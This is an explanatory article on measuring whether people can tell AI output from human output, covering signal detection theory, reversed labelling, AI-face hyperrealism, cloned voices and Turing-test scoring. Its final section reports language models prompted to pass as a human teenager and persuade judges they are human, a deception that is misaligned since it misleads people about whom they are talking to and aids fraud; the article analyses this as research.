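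Calculating d′ separately for each person would avoid the cancelling, but six trials are too few. A score of zero has a z-score of minus infinity, so researchers have to adjust such scores or collect more answers. They also can't ignore the labels by counting a score of 0 as 6, a score of 1 as 5, and so on. Someone who guesses on all six pairs would then average 3.9, or 66%, and would appear able to tell machine output apart.

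A fairer method follows the idea in Brakerski and Goldreich's proof. The experimenter uses some of a person's answers to find out whether that person's labels are reversed, and scores only the rest. With six pairs, for example, if someone mistakes the machine for the human in at least two of the first three, the experimenter reverses their answers to the last three. Someone who guesses will still average 50% on those three, while someone who is always right or always wrong will score 100%.

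### Why people find the strongest sample more easily than the odd one

Tests that don't ask for a label avoid this problem, but people score lower on them. Food scientists found this long before anyone applied such tests to AI. In the triangle test, a taster gets three samples, two of them alike, and picks the odd one out. In three-way forced choice, the taster gets the same kind of trio but picks the strongest sample. The chance of guessing correctly is one in three in both tests, yet the same tasters do clearly better when they look for the strongest. In 1970 N. T. Gridgeman described this as the paradox of "discriminatory non-discriminators", because people who seem unable to tell the samples apart in one test can do so in the other.

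The Dutch psychologist Jan Frijters resolved the paradox in 1979. *Obituary* (2022), an account of his work in the journal *Chemical Senses*, attributes the difference to participants knowing, in forced choice, whether the target is more or less intense than the others. A taster who knows only that the samples differ in sweetness, and not whether the odd one is sweeter or less sweet, still has to compare the distances between the samples.

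Suppose two weak samples give impressions of strength of 1 and 4, and the strong sample gives 5. A taster looking for the strongest sample picks the 5 and is right. A taster looking for the odd one out picks the 1, because 4 and 5 are close together, and is wrong. The two tasters have the same impressions and differ only in their decision rule. Less often, the strong sample happens to taste much weaker than both of the others, and then only the taster looking for the odd one out is right.

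At a d′ of 1, tasters find the odd sample about 42% of the time in the triangle test and the strongest sample about 63% of the time in three-way forced choice. Bi and Kuesten's worked examples agree, giving a d′ close to 1 for 42 correct answers out of 100 in the triangle test, 64 in three-way forced choice, and 76 in forced choice between two samples.

Frijters (1980), in *Three-stimulus procedures in olfactory psychophysics*, tested the explanation on 18 employees of a poultry research institute. They sniffed paper strips dipped in linalyl acetate, a fragrant chemical, three at a time. In separate sessions they picked the odd strip, the strongest or the weakest. When the two concentrations were furthest apart on the strong side, they found the odd strip in about 57% of trials and the strongest in 78%. These scores convert to d′ values of about 1.8 and 1.6.

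Over all the concentrations, Frijters found no significant difference between the sensitivities from the two kinds of task. The match was close, but with so few people the experiment could have missed a difference of about a quarter. The result still supports the main point, because the raw percentages would have made the same people seem much worse at smelling in one task than in the other.

Frijters gave d′ a minus sign when the variable strip was weaker than the standard. For the triangle test, that sign had to come from the known concentrations, because the answers could show only how far apart the two smells were. A triangle test on faces or essays would likewise give the size of d′ but not its sign.

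This also explains why label-free tests are poor at finding small differences. Observers with a d′ of +0.2 and −0.2 find the odd item equally often, so the score doesn't steadily rise as d′ passes through zero. Near zero, the triangle test's gain over guessing is about 0.09 times the square of d′. At a d′ of 0.2, forced choice between two items gives 55.6% correct, 5.6 points above guessing, while the triangle test gives 33.7%, only 0.4 points above guessing. If the crowd students had looked for the odd clip among three, their d′ of −0.88 would have given a score of about 40%.

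The same squaring occurs in the same–different task. Suppose an observer privately labels each of two items and answers "different" if the labels differ. With p and q as before, this observer answers "different" more often for mixed pairs than for matching ones, and the gap is exactly (p − q)². Brakerski and Goldreich obtained the same gap with one labelled example of each kind. In both cases, comparing an item with another makes the observer's own labels irrelevant but shrinks the gap.

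The table gives the expected scores of an observer with a d′ of +1, who has the labels right, and one with a d′ of −1, who has them reversed. It assumes that each observer makes the best use of the impressions the model allows and favours neither answer.

| Task | Guessing | d′ = +1 | d′ = −1 | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human/machine verdict | 50% | 69% | 31% | sensitivity, if the observer leans towards one answer or the group is split |
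| Forced choice, two items | 50% | 76% | 24% | sensitivity, if the group is split over the labels |
| Forced choice, three items | 33% | 63% | 11% | the same |
| Odd-one-out (triangle) | 33% | 42% | 42% | small differences, and whether the labels are right |
| Same–different | 50% | 57% | 57% | small differences, and whether the labels are right |
| ABX | 50% | 60% | 60% | whether the observer could name an item without examples |

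If the same people rate both human and machine items, researchers can also calculate d′ from realism ratings by treating each step of the scale as a dividing line. Ratings of machine items alone give F without H, so researchers cannot calculate d′ from them.

Label-free tests can also pick up differences that the testing itself creates. On some trials, Frijters's participants unknowingly received three identical strips and had to pick the strongest. They chose the first in 43% of these trials and the last in 20%, because their noses had adapted to the smell by the last strip. Experimenters therefore vary the order of the items. Frijters also suggested changing the question to "Which two of the three stimuli are most similar?", since people often report that all three seem different. That wording would suit faces and essays even better, because all three items really are different.

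### Taste or belief

Someone who picks the simulated crowd every time may not believe that it is real. They may pick it because they find its smooth movement more pleasant. In that case, a negative d′ would not show that they have a mistaken idea of crowds, and it would be misleading to call their labels reversed.

Preference alone can produce very consistent choices. In *Preference can be more powerful than detection of oddity as a test of discriminability* (1992), participants tasted two samples of distilled water and one of tap water. They chose the tap water more consistently when asked for their favourite than when asked for the odd sample, although both tasks gave a d′ of about 1.5. This is Gridgeman's paradox again, because people who choose a favourite follow the same rule as people who look for the strongest sample.

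The choices in the preference task proved that people could taste a difference between the waters, even though nobody had to say which came from a tap. The same reasoning applies to the crowds, because a person can't consistently prefer one kind of clip without responding to some cue that separates the two kinds. Consistent choices therefore show that the person can tell the clips apart, whatever the motive for choosing. Market researchers rely on this. *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability* compares three questions about a pair of products (which one people prefer, which one is Brand X, and whether the two are the same) and treats all three as measures of the ability to tell products apart, each with its own biases.

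Tastes can split a group, as beliefs can. *Preference gives more consistent judgments than oddity only if the task can be modeled as forced choice*, a follow-up to the water experiment by Geelhoed, Ennis and MacRae, found that the data fitted a model in which everyone had the same d′ but 25% preferred distilled water. If such a group had a d′ of 1.5 and each person chose between a glass of tap water and a glass of distilled water, about 68% of the choices would be tap water. A researcher who assumed that everyone had the same preference would calculate a d′ of 0.65 from this result, less than half the true value.

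The objection does limit what the sign of d′ can show. Showing that people hold a false belief about origin takes evidence beyond their choices, such as the reasons they give. Webster and Amos have some of this evidence for the crowds, because the students' comments about rapid movement express a belief about how crowds move, not a preference. Students who scored zero and left no comment might have been following either a belief or a preference.

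## Why do people mistake AI faces for real ones when they can see a difference?

The most detailed evidence about why people attach the wrong labels comes from studies of faces. In 2022 the psychologist Sophie Nightingale and the computer scientist Hany Farid showed 315 people real portraits mixed with faces from StyleGAN2, a 2020 program that generates pictures of people who do not exist. Participants classified 48.2% of the faces correctly. Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) note in *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* that this was not significantly different from guessing.

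Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023), in *AI Hyperrealism*, split the same data by race and found that people had called 69.5% of the White AI faces human but only 52.2% of the real White faces. The mean d′ for White faces was −0.59, so people told the two kinds apart but had the labels reversed. For all other faces the figures were 50.5% and 51.3%. The overall accuracy of 48% had hidden this reversal because White faces made up about a quarter of the set, and people were right about roughly 41% of these and 50% of the rest. Miller and colleagues use the term *AI hyperrealism* for the pattern in which people judge AI faces to be human more often than real faces.

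The team then ran a new experiment with 124 White adults in the United States, using 100 White AI faces and 100 real ones from the earlier study. The real portraits came from the Flickr photographs used to train StyleGAN2, and each resembled an AI face in sex, posture and expression. Nightingale and Farid had already removed AI pictures with obvious errors. Each participant saw 50 faces of each kind, one at a time and for as long as they liked, and said whether each was human or AI and how confident they were.

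Participants called 65.9% of the AI faces human and 51.1% of the real ones, and the mean d′ was −0.49. Four of the five faces they most often called human were AI, and four of the five they most often called AI were photographs of real people, including a man whom 90% of participants took for a computer image.

The mean d′ understates how well people told the faces apart. *Domain-general object recognition predicts human ability to tell real from AI-generated faces* (Chow, McGugin and Gauthier, 2025) points out that individual d′ values in this experiment ranged from about −2 to 2. Their standard deviation was about 1, roughly four times what guessing would produce over 100 faces. About three quarters of the participants had a negative d′ and a quarter a positive one, so their scores partly cancelled out in the mean.

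### Confident mistakes

Miller and colleagues found that people who made more errors with AI faces were more confident (r = 0.39), although they had expected people who were bad at the task to be unsure of themselves. With real faces, people who made fewer errors were more confident (r = −0.24). Both results may reflect the same habit, because in both cases the more confident participants answered "human" more often, which is wrong for an AI face and right for a real one.

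A second measure, meta-d′, avoids this problem by comparing each person's confidence when right with their confidence when wrong. It was negative for 59% of participants, meaning they were more confident when wrong. About half of all participants had both a negative d′ and a negative meta-d′. Miller and colleagues compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are poor at a task overestimate their ability.

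Signal detection theory explains this misplaced confidence more simply. People are most confident about the faces that lie far from their dividing line between real and AI, and someone who has the two labels reversed will get those faces wrong most often. Someone who saw no difference would be about equally confident in right and wrong answers, so the misplaced confidence is further evidence that these participants were responding to a real difference in the pictures.

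### What people saw in the faces

Miller and colleagues started from face-space theory, in which each face is a point in a many-dimensional space centred on the average face. According to the theory, faces near the centre seem familiar and attractive but are hard to remember, because many other faces lie close to them. A generator tends to reproduce the most common features of the pictures it was trained on, so the team predicted that AI faces would look more average, familiar and attractive than real ones, and be less memorable.

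In a later experiment, 610 new people rated the same 200 faces without any mention of AI. This count excludes 44 others who guessed that some of the faces were artificial. Each person rated either the male or the female faces on one of 14 attributes, answering a question such as "How proportional is this face?" on a scale from 0 to 100. The attributes were age, four drawn from face-space theory, and nine drawn from what people in the first experiment had said about their decisions.

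The team combined these ratings with the human/AI verdicts from the first experiment in a lens model, a method that goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It describes each attribute with two numbers. The first, a, is how much more of the attribute real faces have than AI faces. The second, b, is how much the attribute raises the share of people who call a face human, with the other attributes held constant. The contribution of the attribute is

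a × b.

The product of a and b is positive if people use the attribute correctly and negative if they use it the wrong way round. It is zero if they ignore the attribute or if real and AI faces don't differ in it. For example, good proportions were more common among AI faces, so a is negative. People took good proportions as a sign of a human, so b is positive and the product is negative.

| Attribute | Which faces had more of it | What people took it to mean | a × b |
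|---|---|---|---|
| Good proportions | AI | human | −0.47 |
| Familiarity | AI | human | −0.11 |
| Memorability | real | AI | −0.10 |
| Attractiveness | AI | AI | +0.15 |
| Symmetry | AI | AI | +0.15 |
| Consistent lighting | AI | AI | +0.07 |

The three attributes that people misread outweighed the three they read correctly. People also did not use some of the differences between real and AI faces, including how average a face looked. They relied heavily on smooth skin as a sign of AI, but this hardly helped because both kinds of face were about equally smooth.

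The 14 attributes explain a little under half of the effect, although Miller and colleagues write that they explain most of it. The whole effect in the model was −0.41. Controlling for the attributes reduced it to −0.22, so their net contribution was −0.19. The rest must come from something that nobody rated.

Finally, the team gave the average ratings, but not the pictures, to a random forest, a program that combines the results of many simple decision trees. They trained it on the ratings and correct labels for nine tenths of the faces, then used it to classify the remaining tenth. They repeated this until it had classified every face, and it got 94% right.

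The program classified the faces using only what people had reported about them, and those people did not know that any were artificial. Human viewers must therefore have perceived differences that separate AI faces from real ones. The program learned from labelled examples which kind of face each difference indicated. The participants in the first experiment had to rely on their own ideas of what a real face looks like, and the lens model shows that some of those ideas were the reverse of the truth.

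The program reached 94% using the combined impressions of some 300 people. About 22 people rated each face on each attribute, and combining their ratings averaged out most of the individual noise. The 94% therefore doesn't show that each viewer could have done as well with the right labels. Participants in the first experiment judged 43% of the faces correctly on average, so reversing all their answers would have raised that to only 57%. The most accurate participant reached 80%.

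### Does the training data explain the effect?

Miller and colleagues attribute hyperrealism to StyleGAN2's training pictures, about 69% of which showed White people. They think this makes the program's White faces especially average, and therefore especially convincing. This would explain why Nightingale and Farid's participants reversed the labels only for White faces. But the raters in Miller and colleagues' experiment saw only White faces, so the team could not check whether White AI faces are more average than other AI faces.

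Ivory and Nightingale (2026), in *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness*, measured averageness directly. They used software to mark 478 points on each of 400 real faces, 400 faces from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly, a newer generator. They then calculated how far each face was from the average real face of the same sex and race. Both kinds of AI face were closer to the average than the real faces were. But within each combination of source, sex and race, they found no significant link between a face's averageness and how accurately people had classified it.

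They conclude that averageness had minimal influence, but in all eight groups of StyleGAN2 faces, people were slightly less accurate with the more average faces, as the theory predicts. If there were no link, all eight results would point the same way only about once in 128 times. The effect is small, however. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points for each standard deviation of averageness, and StyleGAN2 faces were only about half a standard deviation more average than real ones. This would account for one or two points of the roughly 15-point gap that Miller and colleagues found. The measurements covered only the positions of facial features, so averageness in skin or expression could still matter.

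*Hyperrealism in AI face detection is context-dependent and predicted by object recognition* (Gauthier, 2026), a conference abstract from May, poses a harder problem for the explanation. The real faces were poor-quality webcam photographs, and ChatGPT-4o generated the AI faces in a similar style. In the first study, 68 people saw pairs in which the real and AI faces differed in race and gender. In the second, 101 people saw the same faces in pairs matched on both. Most people in both studies took the AI faces for real, and the effect was not limited to White faces.

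People mistook AI faces for real ones significantly more often when the pairs matched. Gauthier's explanation is that matching made the AI faces' more polished look stand out. The pictures had not changed, so no fixed property of an AI face can fully explain how often people mistook it for a real one. The result also supports a possibility left open by the crowd experiments, that people who had the labels reversed can score lower when a difference is easier to see.

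Gauthier also reports that most people had a high absolute d′, meaning they told the faces apart well, whether or not they labelled them correctly. People who guessed would average about 0.14 in a test with 100 pairs, so a high value would have to be well above that. The webcam photographs also limit the comparison with earlier work, because people may have been responding to the quality of the pictures more than to the faces.

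Neither result rules out a role for training data in StyleGAN2. The same idea is hard to test on ChatGPT because, as *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* notes, the make-up of the training data for ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E is unknown. A broader explanation that would cover both sets of results is that people expect a real portrait to look well proportioned and polished, and choose whichever face comes closer to that, much as viewers of crowds expected real people to move smoothly. Whether they choose the AI face would then depend partly on the photographs beside it.

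### People who get the labels right

Psychologists measure object recognition ability, which they call *o*, with tests in which people tell apart or remember very similar objects, some of them unfamiliar. Gauthier's participants did not need a high *o* to see a difference between the real and the AI faces, but those with a high *o* were more likely to work out which was which, even after Gauthier allowed for age, gender and general intelligence. When the pairs matched, people with a higher *o* also learned the correct labels faster during the test, although nobody told them whether their answers were right.

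Chow and colleagues had found a similar link with StyleGAN faces. They showed 250 people 75 pairs of faces, most of them for a second and a half, and asked which face in each pair was real. *o* predicted people's scores better than face recognition, intelligence or experience with AI did. But they couldn't tell from the scores alone whether *o* helped people see the difference or label it. Gauthier's abstract distinguishes the two and suggests that *o* helps with labelling, at least for her pictures.

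In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Katie Gray and four colleagues tested super-recognisers, people who do exceptionally well on tests of recognising and matching faces. The study used 80 real faces and 80 from StyleGAN3, the successor to StyleGAN2. Some participants judged one face at a time, and others chose between a real and an AI face. The table gives the mean d′ of super-recognisers and of ordinary participants recruited online. Each cell represents a different group of people.

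| Task | Super-recognisers, untrained | Super-recognisers, trained | Ordinary participants, untrained | Ordinary participants, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One face at a time | 0.02 | 0.74 | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| Two faces side by side | 0.18 | 0.58 | −0.32 | −0.09 |

In both tasks, untrained ordinary participants judged AI faces to be real more often than real faces. They also leaned towards answering "real" when shown single faces, but that habit cannot affect the results from pairs, which confirm that they found the AI faces more convincing.

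In about five minutes of training, the experimenters pointed out errors in AI faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and participants then did ten practice trials with feedback. Afterwards, super-recognisers identified AI faces better than chance, while the average for ordinary participants rose to about chance. Gray's team says that training eliminated the hyperrealism effect. This is true of the group average, but ordinary participants as a group still could not reliably identify AI faces.

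Participants also disagreed more than the average suggests. Trained ordinary participants who saw pairs were right 48% of the time, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, whereas guessing on 80 pairs would give a standard deviation of under 6. Some of these participants must have chosen the AI face fairly consistently, and others the real one. The same is true of the untrained super-recognisers, who averaged 54% with a standard deviation of 20 points. The paper's conclusion that they "were not reliably distinguishing" the two kinds of face therefore holds only for the average.

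The training examples gave people a new clue, and the feedback may have taught them that their old clues were misleading. Every trained participant received both, so the experiment cannot show which helped more. Super-recognisers gained at least as much as the others from learning about errors in the pictures, so Gray's team thought the super-recognisers' initial advantage came from something other than spotting those errors.

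Dunn, White and colleagues, in *Too good to be true*, suggest what that might be. They compared 36 super-recognisers with 89 motivated participants of more ordinary ability, and the super-recognisers did 7% better. People who were good at spotting AI faces were also more sensitive to how average those faces looked. Neural networks built to recognise faces also placed the AI faces closer to the centre of face-space. Super-recognisers thus took an unusually average face as a sign of AI, whereas participants in Miller and colleagues' study did not use averageness and took some of the qualities that go with it as signs of a human.

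The preprint *Super-Recognisers can Detect AI-hyperrealism* mentions a "common misconception" about how real faces are spread through face-space. One likely candidate is the belief that average faces must be common because average features are. If features varied independently and followed a bell curve, about 68% of people would lie within one standard deviation of the mean on any one feature, but only about 2% would on all of ten features. Faces that are average in every respect are therefore rare, and someone who knows this has a reason to be suspicious of one.

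Studies disagree about which ability best predicts how well people spot AI faces. Dunn and colleagues found that people who were better at recognising faces were also better at spotting AI faces, across the whole range of ability. Chow and colleagues found that object recognition was the better predictor. Both findings can be true if the two abilities are correlated, because a study that measures only face recognition would then pick up some of the effect of object recognition.

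### Newer image generators

Most of this evidence comes from older programs. The teams led by Miller, Chow and Dunn all used faces from StyleGAN2 or a similar early version, and Gray's team used StyleGAN3. These programs train two neural networks against each other, one to make faces and the other to spot them. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) presents the Dunn study as a warning about "the most advanced face-generation systems", although its faces came from a program that was then about six years old. Ordinary participants in the Dunn study did slightly better than chance, so people do not always reverse the labels even with StyleGAN2.

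Many newer programs use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy* found that people considered diffusion faces less realistic than faces from the older StyleGAN2, but trusted them more. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* gives average trust ratings of 4.70 for the diffusion faces, 4.36 for the older AI faces and 4.03 for real people.

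In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found no hyperrealism with faces from Adobe Firefly, a diffusion program. Their 172 participants saw 20 real and 20 AI faces, each for 2.75 seconds. They judged about 74% of the real faces and 43% of the AI faces to be real, and the mean d′ was 0.85. Participants were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, the opposite of what Miller and colleagues had found.

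The generator may not be the only reason for this. Before the test, participants saw four labelled faces of each kind and then practised with feedback. Without this preparation, more people might have had the labels reversed. The AI faces also looked slightly more distinctive to people than the real ones, although Ivory and Nightingale had found by measurement that Firefly faces are generally closer to the average. Evidently, a face that measures as closer to the average doesn't always look more average to people.

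Sulimani and colleagues found no reversal either. They took White AI faces from Generated Photos, a website that makes AI portraits to order, and real ones from a research collection. They made all the pictures grey and cropped them to an oval that left out the hair. Their 54 participants correctly classified 65% of each kind. In a memory test, the participants recognised 73% of the AI faces and 67% of the real ones, whereas raters in the study by Miller and colleagues had judged AI faces to be less memorable. The results may differ because the faces came from different sources, or because people are poor judges of what they will remember.

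Even these 2026 studies did not all test the latest image generators. Gauthier used ChatGPT-4o, and the Firefly faces came from an earlier experiment. Together, the studies show that hyperrealism can occur with a newer generator but does not always. They do not show how people respond to the best images of late 2026.

### Voices

Cloned voices come closer to being indistinguishable from real ones. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned 40 people's voices with an ElevenLabs tool, using about four minutes of recordings per person. They asked 50 listeners to judge 40 real recordings and 40 clones, each of a single sentence. Listeners judged 62% of the real voices and 58% of the clones to be human. The mean d′ was 0.10, not significantly different from zero.

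This average near zero, unlike some of those for faces, does not seem to reflect much disagreement about the labels. The listeners' d′ values had a standard deviation of 0.41, not far above the 0.28 or so that guessing alone would produce. In a second experiment the mean was 0.13 and the standard deviation was 0.36, which is also not far above the spread expected from guessing. A few listeners may have heard a difference, in either direction, but most apparently heard little or none.

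That result applies to short, edited recordings. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, background noise and other sounds from both the real voices and the clones, which may have taken away useful clues. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) also used ElevenLabs but included spontaneous speech. Its 300 listeners correctly identified 67% of the real voices and 61% of the clones, and did better with longer clips and unscripted speech. They had also heard two labelled examples of each kind beforehand, so the editing may not be the only reason the two studies differ.

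There is weak evidence of hyperrealism in voices. In *The role of prompt, voice, and personality factors*, Diel, Bäuerle and colleagues (2025) had 93 people rate recordings of mindfulness exercises. In some comparisons, they rated the AI voices as slightly more humanlike than the human ones. But one professional voice actress made all the human recordings, so listeners may have been responding to her reading style.

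Lavan and colleagues also tested voices that ElevenLabs had invented rather than copied from a particular person. Listeners called only 41% of them human. These voices are closer to StyleGAN faces than the copied ones are, so they should have been more convincing if a lack of individual quirks were enough to make a machine's output seem human. But nobody measured how average the invented voices were, and other faults may have given them away.

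The experiments also showed how much listeners' judgments of real voices depend on the other voices they hear. They called the same recordings of 40 real voices human 81% of the time when the other voices were invented, but only 62% of the time when the others were clones. A researcher who tested only a new AI voice and compared its score with the 62% might conclude that it sounded more human than people do, even though the same score could be well below the 81%.

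## Is a machine indistinguishable if judges pick it as the human most of the time?

Chatbots raise the same problem as crowds and faces. In Jones and Bergen's three-party Turing test, judges picked one of the machines as the human almost three-quarters of the time. Jones and Bergen count this as a pass.

The participants were 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, the judge had two chat windows side by side and up to five minutes to question both partners. Everyone spent four rounds as a judge and four as the hidden human, and nobody learned between rounds whether they had judged correctly. The 1,023 games had a median of eight messages per conversation.

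The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Llama-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple keyword rules. The three language models received a basic prompt that included recent news, details of the study and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. In other games, GPT-4.5 and Llama also had to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) reprint this persona prompt in *Inverse Turing Bench*. The prompt required the model to leave out full stops at the end of sentences, keep most answers under five words and occasionally use slang such as "ngl".

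The win rate is the share of games in which the judge picked the machine as the human. The last column of the table shows the judges' accuracy converted to d′ with the forced-choice formula.

| Machine | Games | Win rate | Judges right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 254 | 73% | 27% | −0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 247 | 56% | 44% | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 123 | 38% | 62% | +0.4 |
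| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 141 | 36% | 64% | +0.5 |
| ELIZA | 133 | 23% | 77% | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 125 | 21% | 79% | +1.1 |

Under Jones and Bergen's criterion, a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. By this rule alone, a machine could pass because the judges were careless, since people who click at random give every machine a win rate of 50%. ELIZA served as a check. Its win rate was far below 50% in both groups, so the judges were paying enough attention to catch a weak machine.

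The rule also makes passing easier in a small experiment, where only a large difference is significant. With the basic prompt, GPT-4.5 won 42% of its 76 games against Prolific workers, which is not significantly below 50%. But it won 28% of its 65 games against undergraduates, which is significantly below 50%, and Jones and Bergen say it did not pass robustly. They also tested whether any machine won significantly more than half its games, which they call "a much stronger test of model ability". GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt passed this test in both groups.

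### The same score as the simulated crowds

Judges who faced GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt were right in 69 of 254 games (27.2%, d′ = −0.86). The undergraduates who looked for the real crowd in pairs of clips were right 26.7% of the time (d′ = −0.88). Yet Jones and Bergen concluded that their judges could not tell the machine from a person, while Webster and Amos concluded that their students could tell the crowds apart.

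Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of criterion. Jones and Bergen asked how often judges found the human, while Webster and Amos also asked how many students had sorted the clips consistently. If the judges had been guessing, the chance of GPT-4.5 winning 185 or more of its 254 games would have been less than one in a trillion. So the judges, as a group, were responding to some difference between GPT-4.5 and the people it played against. Jones and Bergen treat a win rate significantly above chance as the more robust evidence of a pass, but it is also strong evidence that the machine was distinguishable.

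Their own check with ELIZA leads to the same conclusion. ELIZA's win rate was 27 points below 50%, and GPT-4.5's was 23 points above it. If ELIZA's result shows that judges could tell it from a person, GPT-4.5's result shows nearly as clearly that they could do the same with GPT-4.5.

The evidence also differs. Each student judged six pairs of crowds, so Webster and Amos could count the 140 students who were wrong every time. Each judge met GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt at most once, so Jones and Bergen have only one verdict per judge, and very different groups of judges would produce the same 73%. Every judge may have had a faint, noisy impression that the machine was the more human of the two. Or 46% of them may have seen a clear difference and taken the machine for the human while the other 54% guessed. Or all of them may have seen a clear difference, with 73% reversing the labels and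 27% getting them right.

Jones and Bergen's public data allow a partial test of these possibilities. Each judge was also due to meet Llama with the same persona prompt. Judges who take the persona's style as a sign of a human should tend to pick the machine in both games, unlike judges who are guessing, whose picks should be unrelated.

### Two meanings of "pass"

On one reading, the Turing test measures whether the judge can pick out the human, so a machine passes with any win rate of 50% or more, and a higher rate is a better result. This reading suits someone worried about fraud, because noticing that a chatbot writes differently from most people doesn't protect a victim who still takes it for a person. On this reading, the 73% win rate shows that GPT-4.5, with the right prompt, can deceive lay judges in a five-minute chat even when a real person is there for comparison.

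One can also read it as a test of indistinguishability, in which a perfect imitation wins half its games. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) take this view in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, arguing that a machine "should never 'outperform' humans" and that its best possible score is 50%. They were discussing an earlier experiment in which each judge had a single partner, where the right benchmark is the rate at which judges call people human, not 50%. With two partners, however, 50% is the right benchmark. On this reading, a machine that wins 73% of its games fails about as badly as one that wins 27%.

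Jones and Bergen describe the test in the language of the second reading but apply the criterion of the first. They write that the logic of the test "is one of indistinguishability", but their criterion sets no upper limit on the win rate. In UC San Diego's press release about the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says it is "relatively easy to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans". The data support the narrower claim that judges could not identify the human.

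Judges with mistaken expectations can score below 50% even in a well-run experiment, so Rahimov and colleagues go too far when they add that such a score shows the experiment was badly run. Their specific criticisms of Jones and Bergen's experiment are stronger. Participants played both roles, earned no bonus for correct answers and took no quiz on the instructions, and about a quarter of the verdicts on ELIZA were wrong. Jones and Bergen reply to the last point that many of the judges who mistook ELIZA for a human were not simply gullible. Some chose ELIZA because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one remarked that an AI would not be "so rude".

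### Could a real person win 73% of the time?

Jones and Bergen consider the objection that a machine which does significantly "better" than people has failed as an imitation. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem. One of two real people might win more often because of their personality or way of writing. A machine could then seem more human than most people, just as it could write better poetry or code.

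This would be a good answer if some real people also won about 73% of their games against other people. Jones and Bergen always paired a person with a machine, so their games do not show whether anyone would. Even if such people exist, their win rate would show that judges could tell them from the average participant. The argument therefore supports the claim that GPT-4.5 behaved like some possible person, but not the claim that judges could not tell it from the people it faced. A machine that imitated the full range of participants, instead of always playing the same teenager, would win half its games on average.

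The persona was 19, much younger than many of the human witnesses; the Prolific participants had a mean age of 39. Judges may have compared the persona's short, slangy messages with the human's more careful writing and taken the carefulness for a sign of AI. Both models did better with the persona prompt among Prolific workers than among undergraduates, whose mean age was about 21, which fits this explanation. But the undergraduates also did better against the other machines, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched the model if told to play the same character.

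How the researchers chose the prompt also matters. In an exploratory study, they tried five prompts and seven language models, and kept the persona prompt, GPT-4.5 and Llama because these did best. Selecting for the highest win rate favours whatever best fits the judges' picture of a human, even if it fits that picture better than real people do. To select for an indistinguishable imitation, they would have looked for a win rate of 50%.

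A win rate of 50% would not show that a machine is indistinguishable either. If GPT-4.5 used the persona prompt in 38% of its games and the basic prompt in the rest, it would win half its games overall at the rates in the table. Yet judges would usually pick the machine as the human when it used the persona prompt, and the person when it used the basic prompt.

The press release calls Llama's overall win rate of 56% "statistically indistinguishable from the humans it was compared against". But Llama won 65% of its games among Prolific workers, significantly more than half, and 45% among undergraduates. Chance would produce a gap that wide only two or three times in a thousand. The 56% therefore averages a group that tended to mistake Llama for the person with one that was close to guessing or slightly better.

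### What was in the transcripts

Hager and colleagues, including Jones, tested whether the conversations contained enough information to identify the human. They gave AI judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial program that detects AI text from statistical patterns, picked the human conversation in 89% of pairs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78%, and the people who had held the conversations were right in 55%.

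The persona prompt made machines harder for people and language models to detect, but not for GPTZero. Human judges' accuracy fell from 69% without the prompt to 40% with it, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 96% to 59%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. GPTZero may have had an advantage, because the best AI judges were released after the models they judged and could have been trained on those models' output. It also recognised ELIZA in only 59% of pairs, so it is better at detecting language models than at recognising people. Still, its results show that the persona-prompted models and the people wrote differently, and it needed no knowledge of human nature to detect the difference.

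Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, offer two terms for this situation. It is a failure of encoding if human and machine texts are so alike that no observer could separate them, and a failure of readout if the information needed to separate them is there but the judge does not extract it. In their experiments, people and a GPT model answered questions about short stories involving irony, deception or misunderstanding. More than 3,800 human judges then each saw a human answer and a machine answer about the same story.

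The judges had a d′ of 0.27 when they had to pick the human answer over GPT-5's. A simple statistical model that used features such as punctuation and typing errors identified the source with 92.5% accuracy. The judges therefore scored low because they failed to use information that was present in the answers. With the older GPT-4, the judges had a d′ of 1.10 and the statistical model was 98.3% accurate. GPT-5's answers were harder to identify than GPT-4's, but the difference was much larger for people than for the statistical model.

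Zhao and colleagues also measure separately whether judges miss a cue or misread it. *Overlap* is high if a judge relies on features that separate the sources, even if the judge misinterprets them. *Alignment* is positive if the judge links those features to the right source and negative if the judge reverses the links. When people tried to pick the human answer in pairs with GPT-5, their overlap was no higher than chance could explain. They seem to have missed most of the cues, whereas the judges who met the teenage persona responded strongly to some cue and misread it.

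The researchers also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its results suggest a useful check for Turing tests. Its d′ was +0.79 when it had to pick the AI answer and −1.11 when it had to pick the human answer, because in both tasks it tended to choose the longer answer, which usually came from the machine. A negative d′ on "Which one is human?" can therefore come from a habit of picking whichever item stands out, without any belief about what humans are like.

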